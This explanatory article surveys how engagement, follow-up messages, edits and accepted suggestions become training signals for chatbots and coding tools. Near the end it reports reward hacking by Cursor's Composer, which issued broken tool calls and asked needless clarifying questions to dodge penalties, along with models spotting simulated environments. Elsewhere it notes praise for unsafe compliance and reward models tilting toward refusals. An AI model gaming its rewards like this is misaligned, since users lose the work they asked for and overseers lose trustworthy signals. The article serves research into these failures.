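net value = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*).

If the net value would be negative, she doesn't open the app at all.

The table applies these formulas to an invented video feed and three possible replacements, with *W* equal to 1.

| Version | Value per video (*v*) | Videos she wants | Moreishness (*p*) | Videos she watches | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
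| Original | 3 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| More interesting | 3 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 18 |
| More moreish | 3 | 5 | 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| Padded | 1.5 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 4.5 |

An A/B test that counted videos would show the same increase in all three cases, from five to nine, but only the more interesting version leaves her better off. With the moreish version, she wants five videos and watches nine. The padded version involves no loss of self-control. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. A chatbot could do the same by spreading a simple answer over several replies.

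If *p* rises to 0.9, she watches 14 videos and her net value falls to 1. At 0.92 her net value would be negative, so she stops using the app. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the level that produces the longest sessions leaves the user with no net value. They offer this as an explanation for why some heavy users suddenly delete their accounts.

In this model, the user's reflective self decides whether to open the app, so a return visit provides information that session length doesn't. But it shows only that she expects to gain something, not how much, because she would return for a net value of 1 as well as for 10.

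Some moreishness can be worth having if the tempting videos are also better. Engagement is a reasonable guide to value when nothing on offer is very moreish and everything is about equally valuable. The platform in the model is designed only to benefit its users, so the harm comes from misreading their behaviour and would remain without advertising.

The model shows how engagement and value could diverge, but not how often they do. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who stayed off social media were no less happy than before, and some seemed happier. The model also assumes from the start that the reflective self's preferences are the right ones, and so that acting against them is a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann say nobody can avoid making some assumption about what counts as a mistake.

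### What Twitter users said they wanted

Twitter, now X, offered two timelines, which made it possible to compare behaviour with stated preferences. One ranked tweets by how likely the user was to engage with them, for example by replying, retweeting or lingering for at least two minutes. The other showed recent tweets from the accounts the user followed, newest first. In Twitter's own randomised experiments, people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking.

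For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023, who completed 1,730 surveys in total. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the engagement ranking would have shown each person, hiding them as it did so. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from the other timeline. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to be shown tweets like each one. The researchers scored "yes" as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1.

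Participants barely preferred the engagement ranking, which had an average score of 0.53, compared with 0.51 for the newest tweets. For political tweets, they preferred the newest, which scored 0.52, compared with 0.47 for the engagement ranking. The first difference was 0.06 standard deviations across participants, and the second was 0.18.

According to Milli and colleagues' essay on the audit, 62% of the political tweets chosen by the engagement ranking expressed anger, compared with 52% in the newest-first timeline, and 46% expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 38%. Tweets from the engagement ranking also left people feeling worse about their political opponents.

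Twitter's users clearly preferred the engagement ranking if judged by time spent, but their answers suggested that they hardly cared, and that in politics they slightly preferred the simpler timeline. The two-selves model predicts this kind of gap, but the audit doesn't show that people disliked what the ranking chose. Even for political tweets, the average answer was about halfway between "indifferent" and "yes". The audit also compared whole timelines without matching each person's clicks to their own answers, so it can't identify which actions were misleading signals of what people wanted.

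The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. They also answered questions about twenty tweets in a row, which is unlike ordinary scrolling. Earlier recommendations had influenced which accounts people followed, so the newest-first timeline isn't a neutral baseline.

A newer audit, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), compared the values expressed in the feeds of 715 American users with the values those users said they held. The researchers also found a mismatch, which they traced to tensions within engagement.

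### The case for behaviour

Stated preferences have faults too. Milli and colleagues also selected the ten tweets each participant said they most wanted. These were less angry and less partisan than the tweets the engagement ranking chose, but mostly because fewer came from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. Tweets from the other side made up 16% of political tweets in the engagement ranking, compared with 11% in the newest-first timeline. A platform that followed people's stated preferences might therefore narrow the range of views they read.

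Answers also depend on how someone asks. Ashton and Franklin note that people may misreport their preferences and that the wording of a question can influence them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions can change what people say about their values. People also can't say much about things they have never tried. Someone who has never heard a style of music may reject it in a survey, then play it every day after a friend introduces her to it.

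Other answers describe the person someone would like to be. Ashton and Franklin discuss guilty pleasures, such as a film someone enjoys but wishes she didn't. They point out that this doesn't mean she wants to lose the pleasure. A service that removed all such films would follow her opinion of her own taste, but she might enjoy her evenings less.

Behaviour can correct some of these errors because acting on a preference usually requires giving something up, if only time. Milli and colleagues suggest using survey answers to help interpret engagement data rather than replace it, since surveys are sparse and can be expensive. Both kinds of evidence become harder to interpret if the system changes what people want, a possibility that *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines in detail.

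Suppose the woman who wakes at four tells the sleep assistant that she wants a complete programme, with a fixed bedtime and a daily diary. She has abandoned three such programmes, but she did once move her last coffee to noon when the assistant suggested it. Her behaviour shows which advice she can use, and an assistant that relied only on her answers would keep giving her plans she never follows. But if it relied only on her behaviour, it would learn to suggest whatever is easiest, and might never again mention the doctor's appointment she keeps putting off.

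## How do follow-up messages become a training signal?

Suppose the sleep assistant suggests giving up coffee after noon, and the woman replies that she doesn't drink coffee. Her reply shows why the advice doesn't help her, which a click or a copy wouldn't. Developers can classify the reply as a complaint and train the model to give answers like the previous one less often. They can also have a model rewrite the answer without the coffee advice and train on the new version. Or they can show the model its original answer together with her reply, measure how the reply changes the probability it assigns to each word of that answer, and train on those changes.

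### Sorting messages into praise and complaint

In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) sorted user feedback into five kinds. A user may rephrase the request, point out an error and correct it, point out an error without correcting it, ask for something the answer left out, or praise the answer. All but praise count as negative, and a change of subject doesn't count as feedback. One of the researchers read 300 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection from a site where people compare chatbots, and set aside those that were offensive or not in English. Of the remaining 223, 77 contained feedback. Only 9 of the 101 pieces of feedback were praise.

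To cover the whole collection, the researchers gave the list of categories to a language model, Mixtral. On the conversations they had already labelled, it flagged 134 passages, 58 of them correctly, and missed 43 of the 101 real cases. Some of its errors were debatable. For example, one user asked a chatbot how it worked and then whether she could make it on her own computer. Mixtral counted the second question as asking for clarification, while the researchers counted it as a new request. Without the categories, Mixtral flagged 693 passages that matched none of the researchers' labels.

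The full run produced 173,859 examples, with about 15 negative examples for every positive one. Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained the model Mistral-7B on about 8,400 answers that users had praised. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, the trained model beat the original 78% of the time, and a model trained on the same number of randomly chosen answers beat it 75% of the time. The original had not been trained for conversation, so even random answers helped. Choosing praised answers added about three percentage points, or four to six according to two other automatic judges.

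Liu and colleagues labelled every user message in about a hundred conversations and found that feedback becomes more common as a conversation goes on. In WildChat, 85 of 86 messages from the fifth turn onwards contained feedback. Even so, feedback was hard to detect automatically. With an improved prompt, GPT-4o-mini found 36% of the feedback in full conversations, and 61% of the messages it flagged were correct.

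Praise can also reward the wrong answers. Liu and colleagues found that requests followed by praise were slightly more toxic than average. Users tended to praise the model for going along with requests it should have refused, and some praised it to encourage it to go further.

### Follow-ups as a reward model

Labels like these can also train a reward model. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, had a language model sort follow-ups in WildChat into five levels of satisfaction. In a first sample of 10,000 messages, 82% were neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive. They discarded the neutral ones that remained after some further sorting, which left about 186,000 answers with labels from 1 (rejection) to 4 (clear satisfaction). The reward model learns the probability that an answer's label exceeds each level, and its score is

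*R* = 1 + P(label > 1) + P(label > 2) + P(label > 3).

If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 2.6. This method assumes that the levels have an order, but not that they are equally far apart.

To find more positive examples, Peng and colleagues counted a relevant follow-up question as mild approval, because it shows the user is engaged. Don-Yehiya and colleagues counted requests for missing detail as mild complaints. *MonitrLLM* (2026), which collected conversations along with participants' own reports of failure, gives some support to the second view. Participants reported failure in 30.0% of conversations with a follow-up and 12.0% of those without one. This comparison covers follow-ups of every kind, so a particular question may still be a good sign.

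Refusals caused a different problem. Users often complain when a chatbot rightly refuses a dangerous request, so a correct answer gets labelled as bad. Peng and colleagues used a language model to find these cases and corrected 572 labels, about 0.3% of the data. They then tested a small version of the reward model on pairs of answers to sensitive requests. With the corrections, it scored the proper refusal higher in 90.4% of pairs, compared with 28.5% without them. But on harmless requests, it scored the helpful answer above the refusal only 72.0% of the time, down from 97.0%.

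Peng and colleagues used the reward model to compare answers that Llama 3.1 8B wrote during training, which raised Llama's average over six benchmarks from 58.1 to 62.6. A conventional reward model, trained on comparisons between answers, raised it to 60.4. When they instead scored a fixed set of answers written before training began, the average rose only to 58.6, which suggests that using answers written during training (on-policy data) mattered a great deal.

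### Rewriting the earlier answer

A label records that the woman was unhappy but not that coffee was the problem. To use that kind of detail, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to requests that had led to complaints. In one version they gave it the complaint, and in the other only the original request. They trained two older models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on the new answers. For comparison, they also trained on new answers to randomly chosen requests, and tried a method called KTO, which makes praised answers more likely and criticised ones less likely.

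The table gives their results with WildChat data. MT-Bench has 80 short questions, while WildBench has longer and more complex requests from real users. Higher scores are better on both, but the scales differ.

| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Praise and complaint labels (KTO) | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
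| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers after complaints, complaint hidden | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers after complaints, complaint shown | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Showing the complaint gave the best scores on the short questions, but on the long ones it did worst of the three ways of producing new answers. With LMSYS data, it also did worst of the three on WildBench, and it improved MT-Bench scores only for Vicuna. Much of the improvement in the table came from copying a stronger model, since new answers to random requests raised Mistral's WildBench score by 75 points.

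Liu and colleagues suggest that training on complaints teaches a model to guess at wishes users haven't stated, which may make it follow detailed instructions less closely. An answer that leaves out coffee is right for the woman who wakes at four, but her first message didn't mention what she drinks. A model trained to give that answer to her first message may learn to leave out coffee for everyone.

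Jin and colleagues tried to avoid this with a method from Meta called *reinforcement learning from human interaction* (RLHI). A language model first summarises each user's past conversations in a short *persona*, which might record that the user likes statistics. When the user criticises an answer, the model rewrites it to address the criticism. The rewrite and the original form a pair for *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), with the persona included in the prompt.

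DPO compares the model with a frozen copy of itself from before training. Let *a* be the logarithm of how many times likelier the rewrite has become, and *b* the same for the original answer. Training increases

log σ(*β*(*a* − *b*)),

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and *β* controls the strength of the preference. At the start *a* and *b* are both 0, so σ is 0.5. If the rewrite becomes twice as likely and the original half as likely, σ rises to 0.8 when *β* is 1.

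Many requests have no follow-up, so RLHI has a second method for them. The model writes 64 answers, and an existing reward model scores each one using a description of the user (the persona). The highest- and lowest-scoring answers then form a pair. This reward model hasn't learned from the user's reactions.

Jin and colleagues tested both methods by having OpenAI's o3 compare Llama 3.1 8B's answers with ChatGPT's original ones, taking each user's history into account. The last column comes from AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard test that doesn't involve particular users.

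| Training | Overall wins against ChatGPT | Wins on personalisation | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 38.2% | 20.9% |
| Rewrites that ignore the complaint | 46.3% | 52.5% | 34.7% |
| Rewrites that use the complaint | 52.0% | 54.6% | 35.2% |
| Reward model without persona | 47.9% | 52.7% | 77.0% |
| Reward model with persona | 51.3% | 61.0% | 77.9% |

Complaints and personas helped when the judge considered the individual user, but made almost no difference on the standard test. This fits the idea that a complaint is mostly information about one person and one request. In a small study, ten people also preferred the models trained with each method to the original Llama about 73% of the time.

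RLHI's rewriting method depends heavily on filtering. Jin and colleagues discarded rewrites that the reward model scored below the original answer, along with other low-quality examples. Training on rewrites improved the result on users' own conversations by 23.4 points with the filter, but by only 2.5 without it. The method therefore still relies on conventional preference data, which was used to train the reward model. The complaints also didn't quite match the answers, because Jin and colleagues had replaced ChatGPT's side of the conversations with text from Llama. In a separate test on reasoning, rewriting raised average accuracy from 26.5% to 31.8%, but the users in that test were simulated and pointed out errors that human annotators had already located. Real users are less reliable and sometimes "correct" a right answer.

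### Rereading the answer with hindsight

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* describes *self-distillation policy optimisation* (SDPO), a method that needs neither labels nor rewrites. A chatbot can often identify what was wrong with its answer once the user has replied. SDPO uses this by having the model learn from a version of itself that has the user's reply, which is why it is called self-distillation.

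A language model writes an answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, giving each possible next token a probability. After the user replies, the researchers add her reply to the original prompt, described as a future message that should guide the answer. The same model then goes through its old answer again and calculates a new probability for each token, without writing anything new. The score of each token is

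score = log(probability with the follow-up / probability without it).

Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely, in proportion to the score.

In the example about water, the user wanted only YES or NO, but the model wrote "YES, water is wet." The probabilities below are invented to show how the calculation works.

| Token | Without the follow-up | With the follow-up | Score |
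|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.80 | 0.88 | +0.10 |
| , | 0.60 | 0.03 | −3.00 |
| water | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.22 |
| is | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| wet | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| . | 0.80 | 0.88 | +0.10 |

The comma has by far the lowest score because the model could have stopped there. Making the comma less likely makes the one-word answer more likely. The words "is" and "wet" barely change, because they naturally finish a sentence that has already begun. A single label for the whole answer would have penalised "YES" along with the rest.

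The method also handles changes of subject. If a user receives a draft email and then asks what 27 times 4 is, the scores are close to zero and the model hardly changes. Relevant messages, including positive reactions, produce much stronger scores.

The researchers trained four models on 14,000 conversations, containing about 50,000 follow-ups, from a part of WildChat selected for signs of feedback. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the answers, so the data was off-policy. The table gives each model's scores before and after training. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions, the hard prompts cover mathematics and coding, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge.

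| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | ArenaHard, hard prompts | ArenaHard, creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B-SFT | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B-DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

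The only clear decline was Qwen3-4B's drop from 9.0 to 7.8 on the hard prompts. The same model had the largest gain, on AlpacaEval, and most of the other changes were small. Ordinary training on the answers in the logs cut Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score to 18.9, so the improvement didn't come from imitating those answers. Selecting the conversations helped, since with a random sample of WildChat, Qwen3-8B gained only 1.4 points on AlpacaEval and lost 0.6 on the hard prompts.

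SDPO cannot distinguish a fair complaint from an attempt to make the model misbehave. The researchers warn that users could exploit this to steer a model towards unsafe behaviour over time.

### What the proof assumes

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* also offers a proof that SDPO moves a model towards what the user values, under two assumptions that its authors call idealised. The first is a version of the noisy-choice model that Jeon and colleagues used, in which a user is more likely to send a message if it brings her a higher reward. The second is that the model follows Bayes' rule when it rereads its answer:

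P(answer | prompt, message) ∝ P(answer | prompt) × P(message | prompt, answer).

The score of a whole answer, averaged over the messages the user might send, is therefore *r* − log *Z*, where *r* is the answer's value to the user and *Z* is a normalising term.

The second assumption doesn't fit the example about water. Suppose the model was equally likely to write "YES" or the full sentence, and that 1% of users would complain after the first and 30% after the second. By Bayes' rule, a complaint raises the probability that the model wrote the full sentence from 50% to 97%. Training on this change would reinforce the answer that the user disliked. SDPO instead makes that answer less likely, because its prompt tells the model to use the message as guidance.

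The normalising term is also a problem because it differs between answers. If one answer is worth 1 to the user and another is worth 5, whatever she writes next, then log *Z* is 1 for the first and 5 for the second, and both score zero. The benchmark results therefore support SDPO much more than the proof does.

### Deciding what to learn from a message

When a user asked for a more formal version of an email, SDPO gave strongly negative scores to words such as "Hey" and "Quick". This would make future work emails more formal, including for people who like them friendly.

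*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called SLIFT, which is meant to separate general lessons from particular ones. A language model splits each follow-up into parts and labels each part by whether an answer could fully meet the original request without it. The part is a *Fix* if the answer couldn't, as with a factual correction, and a *Spec* if it could, as with a wish for an analogy about kitchens. Unrelated or unclear parts are *Null*. The woman's remark about coffee would be a Spec, because nothing in her first message ruled coffee out.

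SLIFT then trains two small sets of extra weights. One set learns the Fixes by self-distillation, so they become part of the model's normal behaviour. The other learns from the Specs to read a finished answer and either leave it alone or suggest a specific change. Null parts have no effect on training.

On MemoryBench, where another language model plays the user, SLIFT raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 49.2 to 55.9, while SDPO raised it to 49.6. SLIFT raised Ministral3-14B's score from 49.8 to 53.2, while SDPO lowered it to 48.7. When the researchers trained Fixes and Specs into the same weights, Ministral3-14B scored only 51.1, which supports keeping them separate.

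Training on real feedback from WildChat improved Ministral by 3.8 points on IFEval and 2.5 on AlpacaEval. But on new WildChat requests, Peng and colleagues' reward model preferred its answers to the logged ones only about one percentage point more often than before. The quality of the messages may be part of the reason. Feedback was relevant, specific and possible to act on for 97.0% of tasks in the simulated data, but only 50.4% in the real data. Results from simulated users may therefore overstate what these methods can do. The same caution applies to SDPO's most striking result, in which the trained model beat the original in over 95% of comparisons after 200 interactions with a simulated user told to comment on each answer's style.

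Another approach stores what the system learns about each user as text. In *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization* (Hwang, Mitra and colleagues, 2026), the model writes down possible preferences, each with a confidence from 1 to 5, and revises them as evidence accumulates. The model sees this list during self-distillation and when it answers. A version that also kept summaries of past conversations beat self-distillation on the raw history in all nine comparisons, by 0.4 to 6.5 points. Updating a single running summary did worse than using the raw history in six of the nine. The researchers attribute this to early errors carrying forward and recent evidence overwriting older preferences.

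### When users leave

SDPO and RLHI's rewrite method get no training signal from an answer if the user doesn't reply to it. About 6,000 of the 20,000 conversations available for SDPO contained only one exchange, so the researchers left them out. The last answer in each remaining conversation also has no follow-up, whether the user left satisfied or gave up.

In the *MonitrLLM* data, 38.5% of conversations had no follow-up, and participants reported failure in 12.0% of these. Those failures were about one in five of all the failed conversations. Training on follow-ups misses them, and it also misses many answers that worked, because most people who left after one answer reported no failure. A reward model such as WildReward can score these answers, but it learned only from people who replied, so it has the same problem with silence as a reward model trained on copies.

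Conversations about planning and advice in the *MonitrLLM* data averaged 2.8 turns, compared with 5.3 for coding. A programmer can run the code and report an error within a minute, but the woman who wakes at four may need two weeks to find out whether a suggestion works. If she then opens a new conversation to say that it didn't, these methods will treat her message as a new request unrelated to the advice.

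## How do edits and accepted suggestions become a training signal?

People who use a tool to write an email or code usually keep, change or discard the result within minutes, because they need it for their own work. Suppose the woman who wakes at four asks her assistant to draft an email to her doctor. She deletes two paragraphs of apology, shortens the rest, and adds that she takes tablets for her blood pressure. Her edits produce an email she is willing to send, whereas a follow-up message would only describe what was wrong with the draft.

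### Inferring a preference from edits

*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to turn edits into a written description of what the user likes. Its framework, PRELUDE, aims to minimise how much the user has to edit. It measures this by *edit distance*, the smallest number of tokens someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the draft into the final version. If each word is one token, the edit distance between "Hey Dr Lee" and "Dear Dr Lee" is 1.

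Their algorithm, CIPHER, starts each task by finding the most similar past tasks and the preferences it recorded for them. A language model merges these preferences into one description, and the assistant writes a draft with the description in its prompt. If the user changes the draft very little, CIPHER records the same description for the new task. If she changes it more, the language model compares the two versions and writes down a preference that would explain the changes. The assistant's weights stay fixed, so there is no need to train a separate model for each user. Users can also read and correct the descriptions.

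In the main tests, GPT-4 wrote the drafts and also played the user, whose preferences depended on the kind of document. For example, summaries of film reviews had to be in question-and-answer form, and summaries of Wikipedia pages in bullet points. Over 200 tasks, CIPHER reduced total edit distance by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. An assistant that knew the true preferences reduced it by 86% and 94%. Two simpler methods, which used one description of the user's preferences for every kind of document, led to 20% and 35% more editing of summaries than no learning. One description may not suit every document, since a person may want different things in an email to her doctor and an email to her sister.

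Three people also edited a small sample of summaries. They left 60% of CIPHER's summaries unchanged, compared with 77% of those written with the true preferences. But they were following preferences the researchers had assigned, so this doesn't test whether CIPHER can discover what real people like.

Edit distance measures how much work the user did, which can differ from how bad the draft was. Changing "with food" to "without food" in a note about medication alters about one token, while turning the same note into bullet points may alter dozens.

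### Demonstrations, pairs and costs

*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, by Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, describes three ways to train a model on the same edit. Developers can use the woman's final email as a demonstration and train the model to write it from her original request. They can also rank the final email above the draft and train on that preference pair with DPO. Or they can train a second model to predict the edit distance, then use reinforcement learning to train the first model to write drafts with a low predicted edit distance.

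All three methods train the model to write drafts that users would edit least, while keeping it close to the starting model. A draft that someone leaves unedited because she is in a hurry therefore counts as much as one she loved.

Demonstrations work best when users fix everything. Let *γ* be the smallest chance that a user's edit turns a draft into the ideal one. Misra and colleagues prove that

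gap after editing ≤ (1 − *γ*) × gap before editing,

where the gap is the distance between the drafts a model tends to write and the ideal ones. If *γ* is 0.8, at most 20% of the gap remains in the edited texts. If it is 0.1, up to 90% may remain. More data can't remove this part of the gap, because the model is learning to write what users settle for, including the faults they leave in.

Preference pairs avoid this limit because each edit only has to be an improvement. But the proof for pairs assumes that if an ideal writer would produce version B four times as often as version A, users are four times as likely to change A into B as B into A. The logged pairs also have to resemble the texts the model might write later. Learning from costs needs the least data when the other two methods do badly, the costs follow a simple rule, and the logged drafts include many good ones.

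The researchers tested demonstrations and pairs on Gao and colleagues' two tasks, with Llama 3.1 8B as the writer and another language model as the user. They collected training data separately from a thorough user, who edited for every preference, and a partial user, who edited for only some. The final test always used a thorough user. The table gives the average edit distance divided by the length of the draft, so lower is better.

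| Training | Summaries, thorough user | Summaries, partial user | Emails, thorough user | Emails, partial user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Demonstrations | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference pairs | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both in one model | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing between models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

As the theory predicts, demonstrations from the partial user hardly improved the summaries, and pairs worked better than demonstrations for that user on both tasks. With the thorough user, demonstrations worked better on summaries, but pairs still worked better on emails.

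Misra and colleagues therefore combined the methods in two ways. The first trains a single model on both demonstrations and pairs. The second trains three models (one on demonstrations, one on pairs and one on both) and chooses among them as new edits arrive. This second method favours the model whose drafts have needed the least editing so far, but sometimes tries one it has used less. Both combinations stayed within about 0.16 of the best result in every column, while demonstrations alone fell behind by as much as 0.57 and pairs alone by as much as 0.87.

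The researchers didn't test learning from costs, because the version they analysed was too hard to implement. The experiment also can't show how thoroughly real people edit, which largely determines the choice between demonstrations and pairs.

### Training on the code people keep

Programmers have a reason to edit thoroughly, since their code has to run. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) relied on this at Tencent Cloud, where more than 10,000 people a day used its code-completion tool. Echo treats the code that remains after a programmer's edits as a demonstration.

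When the tool makes a suggestion, Echo saves the code before and after the cursor. It then waits until the programmer moves to another file or changes the saved code on either side. Whatever is then between the two saved pieces becomes the training target, whether the programmer accepted the suggestion, altered it or typed something else. The model can therefore learn from rejected suggestions too. A language model shortens the target so that it can be checked in seconds, and further checks remove broken or unsafe code.

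Sometimes the model should suggest nothing, so the training data includes examples with an empty target. With too many of these, the model made too few suggestions. With 50,000 examples, about one empty example for every ten others worked best.

Over five months of improvements to this process, the share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Among customers outside Tencent, the share was 25.0% with the old model and 37.6% with the Echo model. Inside Tencent, the tool's share of all the code people wrote rose by less, from 35.2% to 38.3%.

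If a third of the code already came from the tool, as that last measure indicates, some of the "human" demonstrations were probably the model's own suggestions, which programmers had accepted and left in place. Dong and colleagues acknowledge another problem, that the final code may be a quick workaround. Other companies' experience suggests that acceptance can be gamed, although Dong and colleagues describe it as a measure that can't be.

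### Cursor's reward for autocompletion

Cursor's autocompletion tool, Tab, predicts a programmer's next change and learns from whether she presses the Tab key to accept it. (SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026 and has since renamed it Grok Build, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build*.) Tab also has to learn when to show nothing, because wrong suggestions are distracting and sometimes even a perfect model couldn't know what the programmer is about to do.

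GitHub's Copilot had an earlier solution to this problem, which Parth Thakkar uncovered in 2022. A small separate model scored each situation on 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion. If the score was below 15%, Copilot showed nothing. Jackson and colleagues instead made the decision part of Tab's own training. In their simplified example, the reward is +0.75 if the programmer accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if she rejects it, and 0 if Tab shows nothing. If she accepts with probability *p*, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

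0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

Showing a suggestion therefore has a positive expected reward only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The expected reward is 0.15 for a suggestion with a 40% chance and −0.15 for one with a 10% chance. Developers who wanted a 40% threshold could set the rewards to +0.60 and −0.40.

During training, Tab varies its suggestions at random, and each reward makes the suggestion that earned it more or less likely. These changes increase the expected reward on average, but this can be relied on only if the suggestions came from the version being trained. If an update stops Tab from suggesting a line that programmers kept rejecting, the old log still contains many rejections of that line but little evidence about what Tab now suggests instead. Cursor therefore has to collect new data from the updated version, called on-policy data, after every update.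 This took 1.5 to 2 hours when the company described the method.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Together, these changes leave the number of accepted suggestions almost the same. If programmers had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now see 79 and accept about 38% of them, which is again about 30. Rejected suggestions would fall from 70 to 49. On these figures, Tab interrupted people less but didn't give them more suggestions they wanted.

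### Short suggestions and long comments

A reward for acceptance can also favour suggestions that are easy to accept but save little work. The figures in this table are invented.

| Suggestion | Characters | Chance of acceptance | Share kept if accepted | Simplified Tab reward | Characters kept per showing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing bracket | 1 | 90% | 100% | +0.65 | 0.9 |
| Function call | 40 | 45% | 90% | +0.20 | 16.2 |
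| Ten-line function | 300 | 25% | 50% | 0.00 | 37.5 |
| The same function with long comments | 500 | 24% | 60% | −0.01 | 72.0 |

The simplified Tab reward ranks the closing bracket highest, although it saves only one keystroke. Cursor's real reward is more complicated and accounts for the suggestion's size.

According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company originally aimed for the highest possible acceptance rate with Copilot, but came to realise that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. *When to Show a Suggestion?* (2023), which used data from 535 Copilot users, reports that many rejections could be predicted well enough to hide those suggestions, but that using acceptance as a reward for deciding what to show can lower the quality of suggestions.

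GitHub then added other measures, including the number of characters that programmers accept and keep in their final code. A newer model raised this number by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. It also responded faster, which may have contributed to both increases.

Counting characters has the opposite weakness, because the function with long comments then ranks first in the table. GitHub had a related problem when an early version of its new model, trained with reinforcement learning, learned to write overly long completions with too many comments. The company responded by penalising unnecessary comments.

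### Composer's training cycle

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, can read files, run commands and edit several parts of a program in response to one request. Its training cycle begins with billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version. Jackson and colleagues convert users' responses into rewards, adjust the model's weights, and test the new version to check that it hasn't become worse. If it passes, they release it and start again. One cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the data is on-policy. Each cycle needs a lot of data because the rewards are noisy.

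Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test. With the improved version, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. The company didn't publish the original rates, the number of users or the margin of error, so it is hard to tell how much these changes matter. The delay before responses also fell by 10.3%, which alone might reduce complaints.

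Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad rewards. The first was to issue broken *tool calls* (commands to read a file or run a program) on tasks it was likely to fail, because Cursor discarded examples with broken calls.

A model can learn to issue broken calls even if nobody rewards them. Suppose on a hard task Composer makes a real attempt 98% of the time and issues a broken call 2% of the time. Real attempts usually fail and earn a penalty, which makes them less likely. The probabilities must add up to 100%, so broken calls become more likely. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

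The second way was to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify her request. Composer learned to do this because part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. This was harder to correct because clarifying questions are often useful. If someone asks for "a faster search", Composer may need to know which search she means. But because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed, however rarely Composer edited. Cursor noticed through its monitoring that the rate of edits was falling, and changed the reward to stabilise it. Jackson and colleagues write that editing would have dropped sharply without that change.

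In both cases, Composer had learned a way to avoid risking a penalty. Tab has such an option by design, since showing nothing earns a reward of 0. This works for autocompletion because programmers can keep typing, but someone who has asked an agent to do a job needs it done.

### Do real users make reward hacking easier to catch?

Jackson and colleagues accept that training on real use increases the risk of reward hacking, because a model can exploit any flaw in how the company collects data and calculates rewards. But they argue that real use also makes hacks more likely to be caught. In a simulation, a model that exploits a flaw just gets a higher score. Real users are trying to get something done and will object when it goes wrong, so each attempted hack helps reveal the flaw behind it.

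In one kind of simulated task for Composer 2.5, a later version, the model has to rebuild a feature removed from a program, and automatic tests determine the reward. Cursor found that creating such tasks at scale can lead to unexpected reward hacking. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who led research on Composer 2, says that models can sometimes tell they are in a simulated environment and try tricks there to get a better reward. Training on real sessions removes the difference between the training environment and real use.

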